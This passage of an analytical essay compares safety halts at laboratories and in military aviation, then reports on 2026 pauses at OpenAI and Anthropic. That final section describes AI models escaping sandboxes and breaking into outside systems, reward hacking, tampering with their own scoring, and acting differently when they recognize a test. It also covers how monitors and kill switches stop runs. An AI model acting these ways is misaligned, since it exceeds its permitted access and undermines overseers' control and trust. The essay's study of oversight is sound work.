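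NIH's announcement gave a reason for stopping work at Fort Detrick but didn't say what would allow it to restart, who would decide or when. NIH may have found it hard to name a condition because a poor safety culture is hard to measure, but Los Alamos had faced the same difficulty and still published a list of requirements. Neither the staff nor the public had a standard for judging progress at Fort Detrick. NIH could have reopened the laboratory, changed its work or closed it for good without contradicting its announcement.

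A halt with no stated conditions for restarting can turn into a closure that nobody openly chose. Something close to this happened at a Los Alamos facility where scientists ran experiments on nuclear chain reactions. It stopped most of its work on 9 July 2004, a week before the rest of the laboratory, over a breach of its safety requirements. In November 2005 nearly all of those experiments were still halted, and NNSA had moved the facility's most sensitive nuclear material elsewhere. NNSA had separate reasons for the move, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost work was due to safety.

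### Restarting too easily and never restarting

| | CDC transfer ban, 2014 | Los Alamos, 2004 | Fort Detrick, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Transfers out of 23 laboratories | Nearly all work | All research at one facility |
| What staff had to show | A safety plan with a second check on critical steps | Training for low-risk work; assessments and repairs for the rest | Not announced |
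| Who judged | CDC's working group, safety director and director | Laboratory managers, with NNSA for riskier work | Not announced |
| Order of restart | Patient care first | Lowest risk first | Not announced |
| First approvals | After 13 days | Within about two weeks | Not announced |

CDC and Los Alamos both asked for evidence, yet had work running again within about two weeks. Setting conditions therefore need not mean a long halt for everybody. The work that stays stopped for months is usually the most dangerous. Stanford's linear accelerator stopped after an electrical accident badly injured a worker in October 2004, and it resumed operations the following March. The plutonium facility at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, stopped its program work in January 2005 and by October had approval only for reduced activities.

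An institution that restarts work on a set date openly does so without evidence that the work is safe. One that restarts only after meeting set conditions can make the same mistake less visibly, when its evidence covers only one step of the work, as with CDC's Ebola samples, or amounts to a promise, as with the one-to-one meetings at Los Alamos. People may then return to work less careful than before because they believe the work has been checked.

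The opposite failure is to halt work without defining the conditions for restarting it. Skilled staff leave, samples and equipment deteriorate, and the institution's research goes undone. The halt can still look cautious because it keeps people away from danger while it lasts. And because the head of the institution never has to decide to end the work, nobody has to defend that decision.

A head who orders an urgent halt will often not know on the first day what conditions must be met before work restarts. At Los Alamos, managers met the day after the order to begin grading the work and wrote the conditions afterwards. The first order can still name the person who will set the conditions and the date by which they must publish them. If that date passes without published conditions, the head should have to renew the halt publicly, with reasons, or announce that the work will not restart.

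## Whether stand-downs reduce accidents

Accidents usually fall after a stand-down, but the fall alone doesn't show that the stand-down worked. Leaders order one when the recent count is unusually high, and an unusually high count tends to fall whatever they do. Supporters still cite the fall as proof. Slayton (2022), in *Navy hits pause on flight operations after a string of crashes*, calls stand-downs "proven effective" and gives the US Air Force as the example. It held one in May 2018, and by his figures its serious mishaps fell from 23 in that fiscal year to 15 in the next, and deaths fell from 19 to two.

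### Why the count falls anyway

Take again an organization that averages one serious accident a month and halts after any month with four or more. In the Poisson model, $k$ times the probability of $k$ accidents equals $\lambda$ times the probability of $k-1$. The average number of accidents in the months that trigger a halt is therefore

$$E[X \mid X \ge 4] = \frac{\lambda \, P(X \ge 3)}{P(X \ge 4)} = \frac{0.0803}{0.0190} \approx 4.2$$

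Suppose an organization averages one accident a month and halts work after a month with four. Even if the halt has no effect, the next month will still average one, so accidents will fall by three quarters on average. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even though the underlying risk hasn't changed.

The count also falls when the danger is real and the halt does nothing to reduce it. If the true rate has doubled to two accidents a month, the months that trigger a halt average 4.5 accidents and the months after them average two. The commander sees a 56% drop, even though the accident rate is still double what it used to be.

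Accident rates also tend to return toward their average after unusually good years. *Rising Safety*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's rate of Class A mishaps, which had averaged 1.09 per 100,000 flying hours over ten years, fell to a preliminary 0.44 in fiscal 2014. The magazine's *Aviation mishaps increase after record safe year* reports that the service had 19 Class A flight mishaps the next year, close to its ten-year average of 18.5. Presumably nobody blamed the increase on the record year. The magazine also found that the Air Force's mishap rate reached a ten-year high in fiscal 2024, and that the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in fiscal 2025. If the Pentagon had set up its 2026 task force on mishaps a year earlier, people would probably have credited it with the drop.

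Comparing longer periods reduces this problem but introduces another, because flying has become much safer over time. Oneto (1999), in *Safety Climate Assessment in Naval Reserve Aviation Maintenance Operations*, reports that naval aviation halved its mishap rate in each decade between the 1950s and the 1990s. It lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996. Almost any safety measure introduced in those decades would therefore look successful ten years later.

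Oneto also describes the events of 1996, when naval aviation had 17 Class A mishaps in 75 days, ending with an F-14 crash in a Nashville neighborhood. The commander of naval air forces in the Pacific set up a standing board to study human error, and at about the same time the Pacific Fleet held its two-day halt. In 1997 the Navy had its lowest Class A rate on record. The board, the halt, the long decline in the mishap rate and regression to the mean could each have contributed, and yearly rates are not enough to separate their effects.

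### The Air Force's one-day review of 2018

The Air Force case is better documented than most. Between mid-March and early April 2018, 14 people died in seven flying incidents, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force review says stress, lack of focus on basics are risk* (2018). On 2 May a WC-130 transport crashed in Georgia and killed nine more. General David Goldfein, the chief of staff, then told every wing that flew or maintained aircraft to hold a one-day safety review by 21 May. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force directs one-day operational safety review* (2018) also cited a rise in the mishap rate for manned aircraft since the fiscal year began in October, although the two most serious classes of mishap had become rarer over the previous decade.

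Most wings in the United States stopped flying for the day, and pilots and maintainers discussed what they thought led to accidents. Some units could not stop together. The main drone wing, at Creech in Nevada, held its review in phases, and a fighter squadron deployed to South Korea held its during a break in an exercise.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First* (2018), units across the service raised similar problems. Crews were stressed by the pace of operations, had too little time to practice basic flying, and had fewer aircraft available. They felt pressure to accept risks because the culture was always to carry out the mission, and they admitted to complacency in routine tasks. A single wing can't control most of these causes, because more aircraft and a slower pace require money, people or fewer missions.

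Follow-up varied across the Air Force. A transport squadron in Hawaii, whose crews sometimes worked 24-hour days, added a fourth pilot to its longest flights when it could. The commander at Yokota in Japan learned so much that he ordered a stand-down every quarter. Air Combat Command, which has many of the Air Force's fighters, made no command-wide changes. The Air Force did not require wings to report specific findings or planned changes, and by November it had no service-wide action plan. It had begun some of the remedies it mentioned, such as cutting crews' extra duties, before the halt.

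Soon after the review, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis ordered the Air Force and Navy to get 80% of their fighters fit to fly. In 2017, 49% of F-22s and 55% of F-35s had been fit to fly. Maintainers who had just complained of overwork now had to get many more aircraft ready, despite shortages of experienced colleagues and, for the F-35, spare parts. The new target also conflicted with commanders' talk of leaving more empty time in pilots' schedules.

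### What the Air Force's figures show

Military Times' *Fighter accidents rose in 2019, despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020) reports that Class A mishaps in manned aircraft fell from 30 in fiscal 2018 to 22 in fiscal 2019. Crews flew 1.52 million hours in the first year and 1.49 million in the second, so the rate fell from about 2.0 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours. If the risk had been the same in both years, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Slayton's lower counts, which probably leave out accidents on the ground, give rates of 1.5 and 1.0, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

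Two crashes caused 16 of the 19 deaths in 2018, so the drop in deaths is less impressive than it looks. *Safety First* counts 84 deaths in Air Force crashes over the 11 fiscal years from 2008 to 2018, or nearly eight a year. After a year with 19 deaths, a fall to about eight was the most likely result with or without a review.

Figures for later years weaken the claim further. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives these totals, which appear to cover a wider group of aircraft than the Military Times count:

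| Fiscal year | Class A mishaps | Class B mishaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 | 44 |
| 2018 (review in May) | 30 | 47 |
| 2019 | 26 | 36 |
| 2020 | 30 | 41 |
| 2021 | 21 | 42 |

By 2020 the Class A count was back at its 2018 level, even though the Air Force had just raised the damage threshold for Class A from $2 million to $2.5 million, which should have lowered the count. Crews also flew less that year because of the pandemic, so the rate per flight hour was probably higher than before the review. But if the risk had been the same in all five years, chance alone would produce Class A counts at least this uneven about 70% of the time. An improvement of a quarter or less could easily go unnoticed in these counts, so they don't show that the review failed either.

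Minor accidents are frequent enough to be more informative. The Air Force had 0.46 Class A to C mishaps per 1,000 flight hours in 2020, up from 0.44 in 2019, and the rate had stayed between 0.40 and 0.48 since 2015 (Air Force Times, *Flight hours plunged during COVID, but aircraft mishap rates ticked up*, 2021). The article prints these as rates per 100,000 hours, but the 667 mishaps in 2019 work out to about 0.45 per 1,000. A lasting service-wide improvement should have pushed the rate below that range.

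The combined number of Class A to C mishaps for the F-15, F-16, F-22, F-35 and A-10 rose from 218 to 282 in 2019. Most were Class C mishaps, and the Air Force's explanations included gun jams on older jets and the cost of repairing newer ones.

The Class A flight rate for manned aircraft fell to 0.94 in fiscal 2021, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022), but that was three years after the one-day review. Major General John Rauch, the Air Force's safety chief, was more careful than Slayton. He told Military Times that the 2019 decline had no simple reason and that one better year was no occasion for a "victory lap", though he did not think the decline was pure chance. The review was one of several efforts under way, as the Air Force had also been sharing information with the other services and Congress had created an independent commission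 on military mishaps.

### A lasting programme at Fallon

A better-designed study covers a programme that lasted for years. In 1998 the Navy's school for advanced air combat, at Fallon in Nevada, had a spike in Class A flight mishaps. Staff reviewed past mishaps using a system that classifies the human errors behind each one, from the pilot's mistake to failures of supervision. They then adopted a multi-part plan based on listing and reducing the hazards of each task beforehand.

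*Carrier Air Wing Mishap Reduction Using a Human Factors Classification System* compares mishap rates in the ten years before and the ten years after the plan. It uses Poisson regression, which estimates how the rate of a rare event changes while allowing for the hours flown. Fallon's rate fell by 84%, a statistically significant drop. The rate in the rest of the fleet fell by 21%, which was not statistically significant. Relative to the fleet, Fallon's rate fell by 80% (the ratio of the remaining shares, 0.16 / 0.79, is 0.20). Flying at Fallon was still more dangerous, with a rate of 3.7 compared with 2.4 for the rest of the fleet.

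The fleet is a comparison group, which the Air Force's figures lack. Better aircraft or a quieter decade would have lowered both rates, so such changes cannot explain the gap between them. Regression to the mean can explain only part of the gap. If a base averages one mishap a year and acts after a year with four or more, the ten years before the action will contain about 13 mishaps on average and the ten years after will contain ten, a fall of 24% with no real improvement. Even if Fallon had several bad years in a row, regression to the mean would be unlikely to produce a fall of 84%.

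The study cannot show which part of the plan worked, or rule out some other change at Fallon, such as less demanding exercises. Fallon was also chosen for its bad record rather than at random. The fleet was adopting the same kind of risk management in those years, which would make Fallon's advantage look smaller than it was. The result is good evidence for sustained work on known causes, but little evidence for or against one-day halts.

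### The missing controlled study

There appears to be no controlled study of whether stand-downs reduce accidents. GAO, which has audited military aviation safety, had not studied the benefits of safety pauses by October 2020, according to Audacy's *Will 'safety pauses' help stop military aviation training deaths?*. The available figure for construction is that more than a million workers have taken part in the national stand-down on falls, which doesn't show whether fewer of them fell.

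The nearest thing comes from a 550-bed hospital in New Orleans. Schubert, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events*, report on seven stand-downs between 2021 and 2023. Executives postponed non-urgent projects for six to 11 weeks, and each group of staff had to find and make at least one quick change. Patient care continued, so these events were closer to a review than to a halt. Five have full data:

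| Target | Before | After | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile*, a gut infection | 61 in 12 months | 28 in 9 months | −39% |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines, 2022 | 47 in 12 months | Not reported separately | None detectable |
| The same, 2023 | 46 in 12 months | 5 in 6 months | −79% |
| The same, in three children's units | 13 in 9 months | 7 in 12 months | −57% |
| Falls by patients | 371 in 12 months | 221 in 9 months | −20% |

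The hospital called these stand-downs after months with exceptionally high counts, so regression to the mean affects them too. For example, monthly bloodstream infections seemed to fall for five months from the peak that prompted the 2022 stand-down, but the decline was within normal variation, and two more bad months followed. Without the statistical check, the hospital might have counted the stand-down as a success.

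Schubert and colleagues used a whole year as their baseline, which reduced the influence of any single bad month. The 79% fall after the 2023 stand-down is hard to attribute to chance. That stand-down involved nine groups of staff, compared with six the year before, and made more concrete changes, such as weekday checks of lines and an electronic reminder for nurses.

The result for falls is weaker. Falls had already been declining by 10–15% a year, and the midpoints of the two periods compared are about a year apart, so the earlier trend alone could account for half to three quarters of the reported 20% decrease. Falls that injured patients did not decrease.

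Some of the changes could also have lowered the recorded number of infections without preventing any. In the *C. difficile* effort, the laboratory began canceling tests it judged inappropriate. This avoids false alarms, but a hospital that runs fewer tests will also detect fewer infections. Schubert and colleagues say they have no proof that the stand-downs caused the improvements, and some of the gains against bloodstream infections and falls had faded after six months.

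### Critics and defenders

Mark Paradies, who runs a company that teaches root-cause analysis, argues in *Is it Time for a Safety Standdown?* (2022) that stand-downs have a short-term effect at best, and at worst let managers show concern without changing anything. He points out that similar accidents recur after stand-downs. This is weak evidence, because similar accidents would still recur if a stand-down prevented a third of them. But the hospital's fading gains support his view that the effect is short, as does the Navy's 2017 judgment that performance improves only temporarily after a pause.

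Evidence from naval aviation supports his other complaint, that a halt can take the place of a repair. Before a fatal helicopter accident in 2013, the Navy had received 13 official hazard reports about waves striking helicopters on the decks of its smaller warships. According to Navy Times' *Naval aviation trying to fix flawed safety culture*, changes came only after the accident. Another day of asking crews about hazards would have repeated what the Navy had already been told. Where leaders already know about a problem, a stand-down can look like a response while delaying the decision they should make for their crews.

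Halts could also discourage reporting. If a certain number of mishaps stops everybody's work, a squadron has a reason to estimate damage just below a threshold or to keep quiet about a small accident. Counts of minor mishaps are the best trigger for a halt because they give the quickest statistical warning of a rise in risk, but they are also the easiest to manipulate, since a dented panel is easier to leave out of a report than a destroyed aircraft.

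No study seems to have measured whether stand-downs reduce accidents. The Air Force's figures after its 2018 safety review show no clear sign that they do. Reports of Class D mishaps fell from 913 to 738 in fiscal 2019, but reports of Class E mishaps, the least serious grade, rose from 746 to 1,178. Excluding bird strikes, which nearly tripled for reasons the Air Force could not explain, Class E reports still rose by 29%. If the review made people more willing to report, the counts could rise even as safety improved, which is another reason to distrust them.

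Defenders of stand-downs mostly claim a more modest benefit than fewer accidents. Goldfein said the 2018 review had achieved its aim of making people more aware of safety. That is plausible, since a day without flying leaves time to think about safety, but the awareness probably fades as schedules fill up again.

Leaders can also use a stand-down to tell junior people that they may refuse a task. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases operational safety review findings* (2018) quotes Goldfein as saying that sometimes the right answer is "knock it off", and adds that anyone, whatever their rank, could make a safety call without fear of reprisal. Drone crews at Creech heard that they could hand over to someone else if they became too tired during a mission. The chief of staff can give this permission with more authority than a squadron safety officer. But people will believe it only if they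 see that those who use it aren't punished, and the readiness target gave commanders a reason to discourage refusals.

The best argument for stand-downs is that they give leaders information. The commander at Yokota wanted to hear about problems that leaders missed because they worked far from the flight line, and the Hawaii squadron changed its crews as a result of its review. Such changes last beyond the stand-down, and outsiders can check them. Rauch said that commanders had also sent concerns up through the major commands. But the Air Force did not ask wings for specific findings, so a problem common to 20 wings might have reached headquarters only as a general complaint about tempo.

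### A study that would settle it

Studies of other safety measures show that a proper test is possible. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, gives a high quality rating to an Australian study of a policy against lifting patients by hand. The study covered about 15,000 full-time nursing posts a year, took many measurements before and after the change (an interrupted time series), and had an internal comparison group.

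Squadrons in the armed forces often stand down on different dates, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Headquarters should draw the dates at random, because commanders would pick quiet weeks. Half the wings would halt at once and the rest three months later. Both halves come out of the same bad period, so regression to the mean lowers their accident counts equally, and the season and the pace of operations affect them alike. If the wings that halted first have fewer accidents per flight hour over those three months, the halt is the likely reason. A month-by-month comparison would also show how fast the effect fades.

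Serious accidents are too rare to test stand-downs by comparing wings that halt early with wings that halt late. At 30 a year, each half of the Air Force would expect about four in three months. Even if the halt prevented every accident in one half, the resulting split of four to zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. Class C mishaps, at roughly 50 a month, are common enough to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 40%. Pooling five such stand-downs would lower the detectable fall to about a fifth. The order of May 2018 gave wings about two weeks to halt, which is far too short a period to compare the early ones with the late ones.

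If a study relied on reported mishaps, concealment could distort its results. Researchers could also use flight recorders, which log hard landings and excessive speeds whether or not anyone reports them. To test Paradies's complaint, headquarters could give some of the halted wings money and a deadline to correct the problems they found, and compare them with wings that only held the discussion.

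The waiting wings would have heard about the accidents and the order, and might already be flying more carefully, so the study would measure what the halt adds to that general alarm. Wings would also have to record accidents the same way. Audacy reports that GAO found the Pentagon did not collect standardized mishap data, and that the services did not agree on how to record causes or which training records to keep. Grades also change later because investigators revise the estimated cost of the damage, a Navy spokeswoman told Scripps News (*Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows*). Someone who doesn't know when each wing halted should therefore assign the final grade.

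## What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, halted parts of their work several times in 2026. Nearly all the evidence about these halts comes from the companies themselves, which chose what to stop, did the checking and decided when to restart. Outsiders have checked very few of their figures.

Most of the halts followed incidents in which models accessed computer systems without permission. These incidents happened during training and testing, when developers run a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. Anthropic's first halts came earlier, in April, before the company knew of any such incident.

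### Anthropic in April

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model can sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic saw signs of this while training the model Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved state. By spring, its staff were producing RL environments faster than they could check them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some runs had also accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

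Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments, the ones it uses to train its real models, for about a month. A backlog of small faults prompted the freeze, much as a rise in minor accidents led the Navy to stop its squadrons in May 2018. Anthropic did not report stopping the training runs. While some staff rebuilt the underlying software, the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment had to be re-certified before it could be used in another training run.

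During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after repair. This was a sweep, like the search of laboratory freezers in 2014. Anthropic reported the share it flagged but not the total number of environments, and it admitted that the checks missed some flaws. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. If the checks caught four out of five flawed environments, and those made up 10% of the total, another 2.5%, or one environment in 40, would have stayed in training with its flaw.

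Anthropic also tested what flawed environments do to a model by training one on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations where a second model made up the results of its actions, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly released Claude models behaved as badly. This is the best evidence that the sweep removed a real hazard, but it probably overstates the size of the hazard, because flawed environments made up all of the test model's extra training and only a small part of the production training mix.

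In the same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL to help, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic acted because it foresaw danger. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls did not suit.

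Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but it listed some results. Fewer accounts had standing access to customer data and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's computing clusters now blocked outgoing traffic by default. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the effort took about 37 engineer-years, not counting the researchers' time.

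Exit criteria are a better restart condition than a date, because teams with more to fix stay halted longer. But they cover only the problems that the people writing them thought of. Anthropic later concluded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Claude had already broken into real systems during one such evaluation in January, and nobody at the company seems to have noticed.

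### The incidents of July

In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they also broke into four other services. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Later that month Anthropic found the January incident in transcripts that its scan had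 missed.

Incidents discovered together may have happened at different times. A count by date of discovery depends partly on how hard people are looking, so the Poisson arithmetic used for aircraft crashes, which nobody overlooks, doesn't apply here. The case for halting rested instead on a shared fault. All four incidents that Anthropic found occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, and in each one a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Anthropic could therefore expect to find similar mistakes elsewhere, as the Air Force could when one of its T-38 jets crashed for unknown reasons.

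### OpenAI's halts after July

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted inference with frontier models on its shared research computing clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

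This resembles CDC's laboratory-by-laboratory review of 2014, but outsiders could follow CDC's progress. OpenAI did not say how many workloads it had stopped or cleared. It announced the halts in the company's name, without identifying who had ordered them.

Another concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Astra had performed very well at hacking in preliminary tests. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acted on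 evidence that a future accident could do more damage, whereas the Navy and the laboratories had acted after accidents.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments and tested them by attacking them (red-teaming). The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead to show how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

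The large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements took effect, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described the requirements in general terms, such as stronger isolation and fewer standing permissions, so an outsider can't tell how strict they were. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so it did not restart strictly in order of size. Many Astra workloads had to wait for staff to move them to more secure environments. Work on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) moved first, much as CDC had put patient care first.

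The new monitoring system is easier to assess because OpenAI published targets for it. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated reviewers. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. So a dangerous run could continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored inference, and this extra demand continues after the restart.

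OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July test and planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would act on a real network.

### Anthropic's pauses after July

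After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside partners' evaluations of the hacking ability of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models.

Anthropic's staff used the time to build an automated classifier that detects when a model is trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly has internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff also moved the riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes. A scan of recent internal evaluations turned up various mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes. Models had used some of these mistakes, but Anthropic found no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

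Each kind of work had its own restart condition. Anthropic asked the partners to commit to practices such as verifying the sandbox before every evaluation, stating in the instructions which systems are off limits, and monitoring each run as it happens. By 31 August, a month after it disclosed the first three incidents, Anthropic had resumed outside and internal evaluations and most RL. The most dangerous work stayed halted longest, as it had at Los Alamos in 2004. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier.

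Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in its July scan. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. Because the two searches agreed, they probably missed few others as severe. But both relied on AI, which may have misread the same kind of transcript each time.

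By then Anthropic had revised its July account, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning that the environment was at fault and the models had believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When staff recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still behaved this way about 30% of the time.

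Anthropic therefore restarted its evaluations before it understood why its models had acted as they did. This was probably reasonable, since a properly isolated test protects the outside world whatever the model's reasons. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the restart depended heavily on containment and monitoring. The new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests, while a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

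### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, a research model in training gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a news-agency report, dates the incident to 2 September. However, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the halt to the restart on 1 October, which fits 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a later OpenAI post, also gives the 20th.

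OpenAI used the halt largely to attack its own defenses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and sometimes succeeded. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security hazard, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, so the halt also removed a hazard at other organizations.

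This restart condition is more demanding than most of those in the military cases because it required a test of the safeguards. Someone tried to make them fail, and OpenAI restarted only after repairing what had failed. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, but barred the models from the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards. In the terms used for the laboratories, a moratorium on training with internet access replaced the halt.

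OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, or that the monitors would notice. Since no test can find every weakness, OpenAI probably could not honestly have claimed more. It published the account on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so the public had no chance to question the evidence before the restart.

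The September tests also show that OpenAI restarted in August with too little evidence. After July, it had cut back the connections its models might use to reach the internet but kept some for routine functions. In September, its agents found weaknesses in almost every service behind those connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI had attacked these services as hard in August, it would probably have found at least some of the weaknesses then. CDC made a similar mistake in 2014, when it cleared one step of its Ebola work without reviewing the rest of the experiment.

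According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI credits a monitor with detecting the September incident. In August, the company had made monitoring compulsory for all RL training that involves tools and models at least as capable as Sol. If that monitor was part of the system introduced in August, the summer's halt may not have prevented the next incident but probably made it shorter.

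### A safety case for every run

On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI published guidelines for a lasting restart condition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a given activity is safe enough to proceed. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. The paper called full safety cases "aspirational" for AI because each new level of ability makes models harder to predict than a reactor or an aircraft.

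*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the guidelines' three parts: alignment, containment and monitoring. The alignment part, which concerns what training teaches the model, recommends that developers clean up flawed training tasks, penalize models that exploit them, and block a run if the model recognizes too often that it is being tested. The containment part recommends repeatedly attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model in training, after checking that this is safe. The monitoring part recommends records that nobody can alter and alerts that pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

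Six weeks later, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI was requiring every research workload in which a model works as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. The rule is part of Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs that OpenAI announced on 9 November. How much the rule adds depends on who approves the cases and what evidence they demand. In September, OpenAI was still writing its framework for safety cases.

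When a researcher starts a job, it gets an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorizes that number. After a person or a monitor tells Control Room to stop a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds, although other parts of the job's program may keep running. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

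The main advantage for a halt is that one instruction works on any job. Researchers write their own programs and change them often, so a halt that relied on each program to stop itself would miss some. Staff could also clear jobs one at a time afterwards.

The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop a job. Under the August targets, detecting a problem and ruling out a false alarm could take about an hour, roughly 100 times as long. Control Room also allows a monitor to order the stop without waiting for a person, which would shorten the total delay much more. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figure for false alarms.

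OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company manages risk at each stage of a model's life. During research, it relies on containment. When a model moves to internal use, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse. IT之家 reports that OpenAI no longer considers a sandbox enough to contain a highly capable model and expects the new measures to slow its releases.

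The ban on internet access does not cover internal use, where employees can let a model reach the internet and the company's messages and code. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's own behavior and on live monitoring there. The company had already returned one model to limited internal use, under new controls, after safety failures. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and it adjusted the controls to interrupt legitimate work less often. Relaxing controls with experience is sensible, but it can also weaken the conditions for a restart without any new decision to restart.

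### What outsiders have checked

Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Their review also does not serve as a check on the 1 October restart, which was based on OpenAI's own tests.

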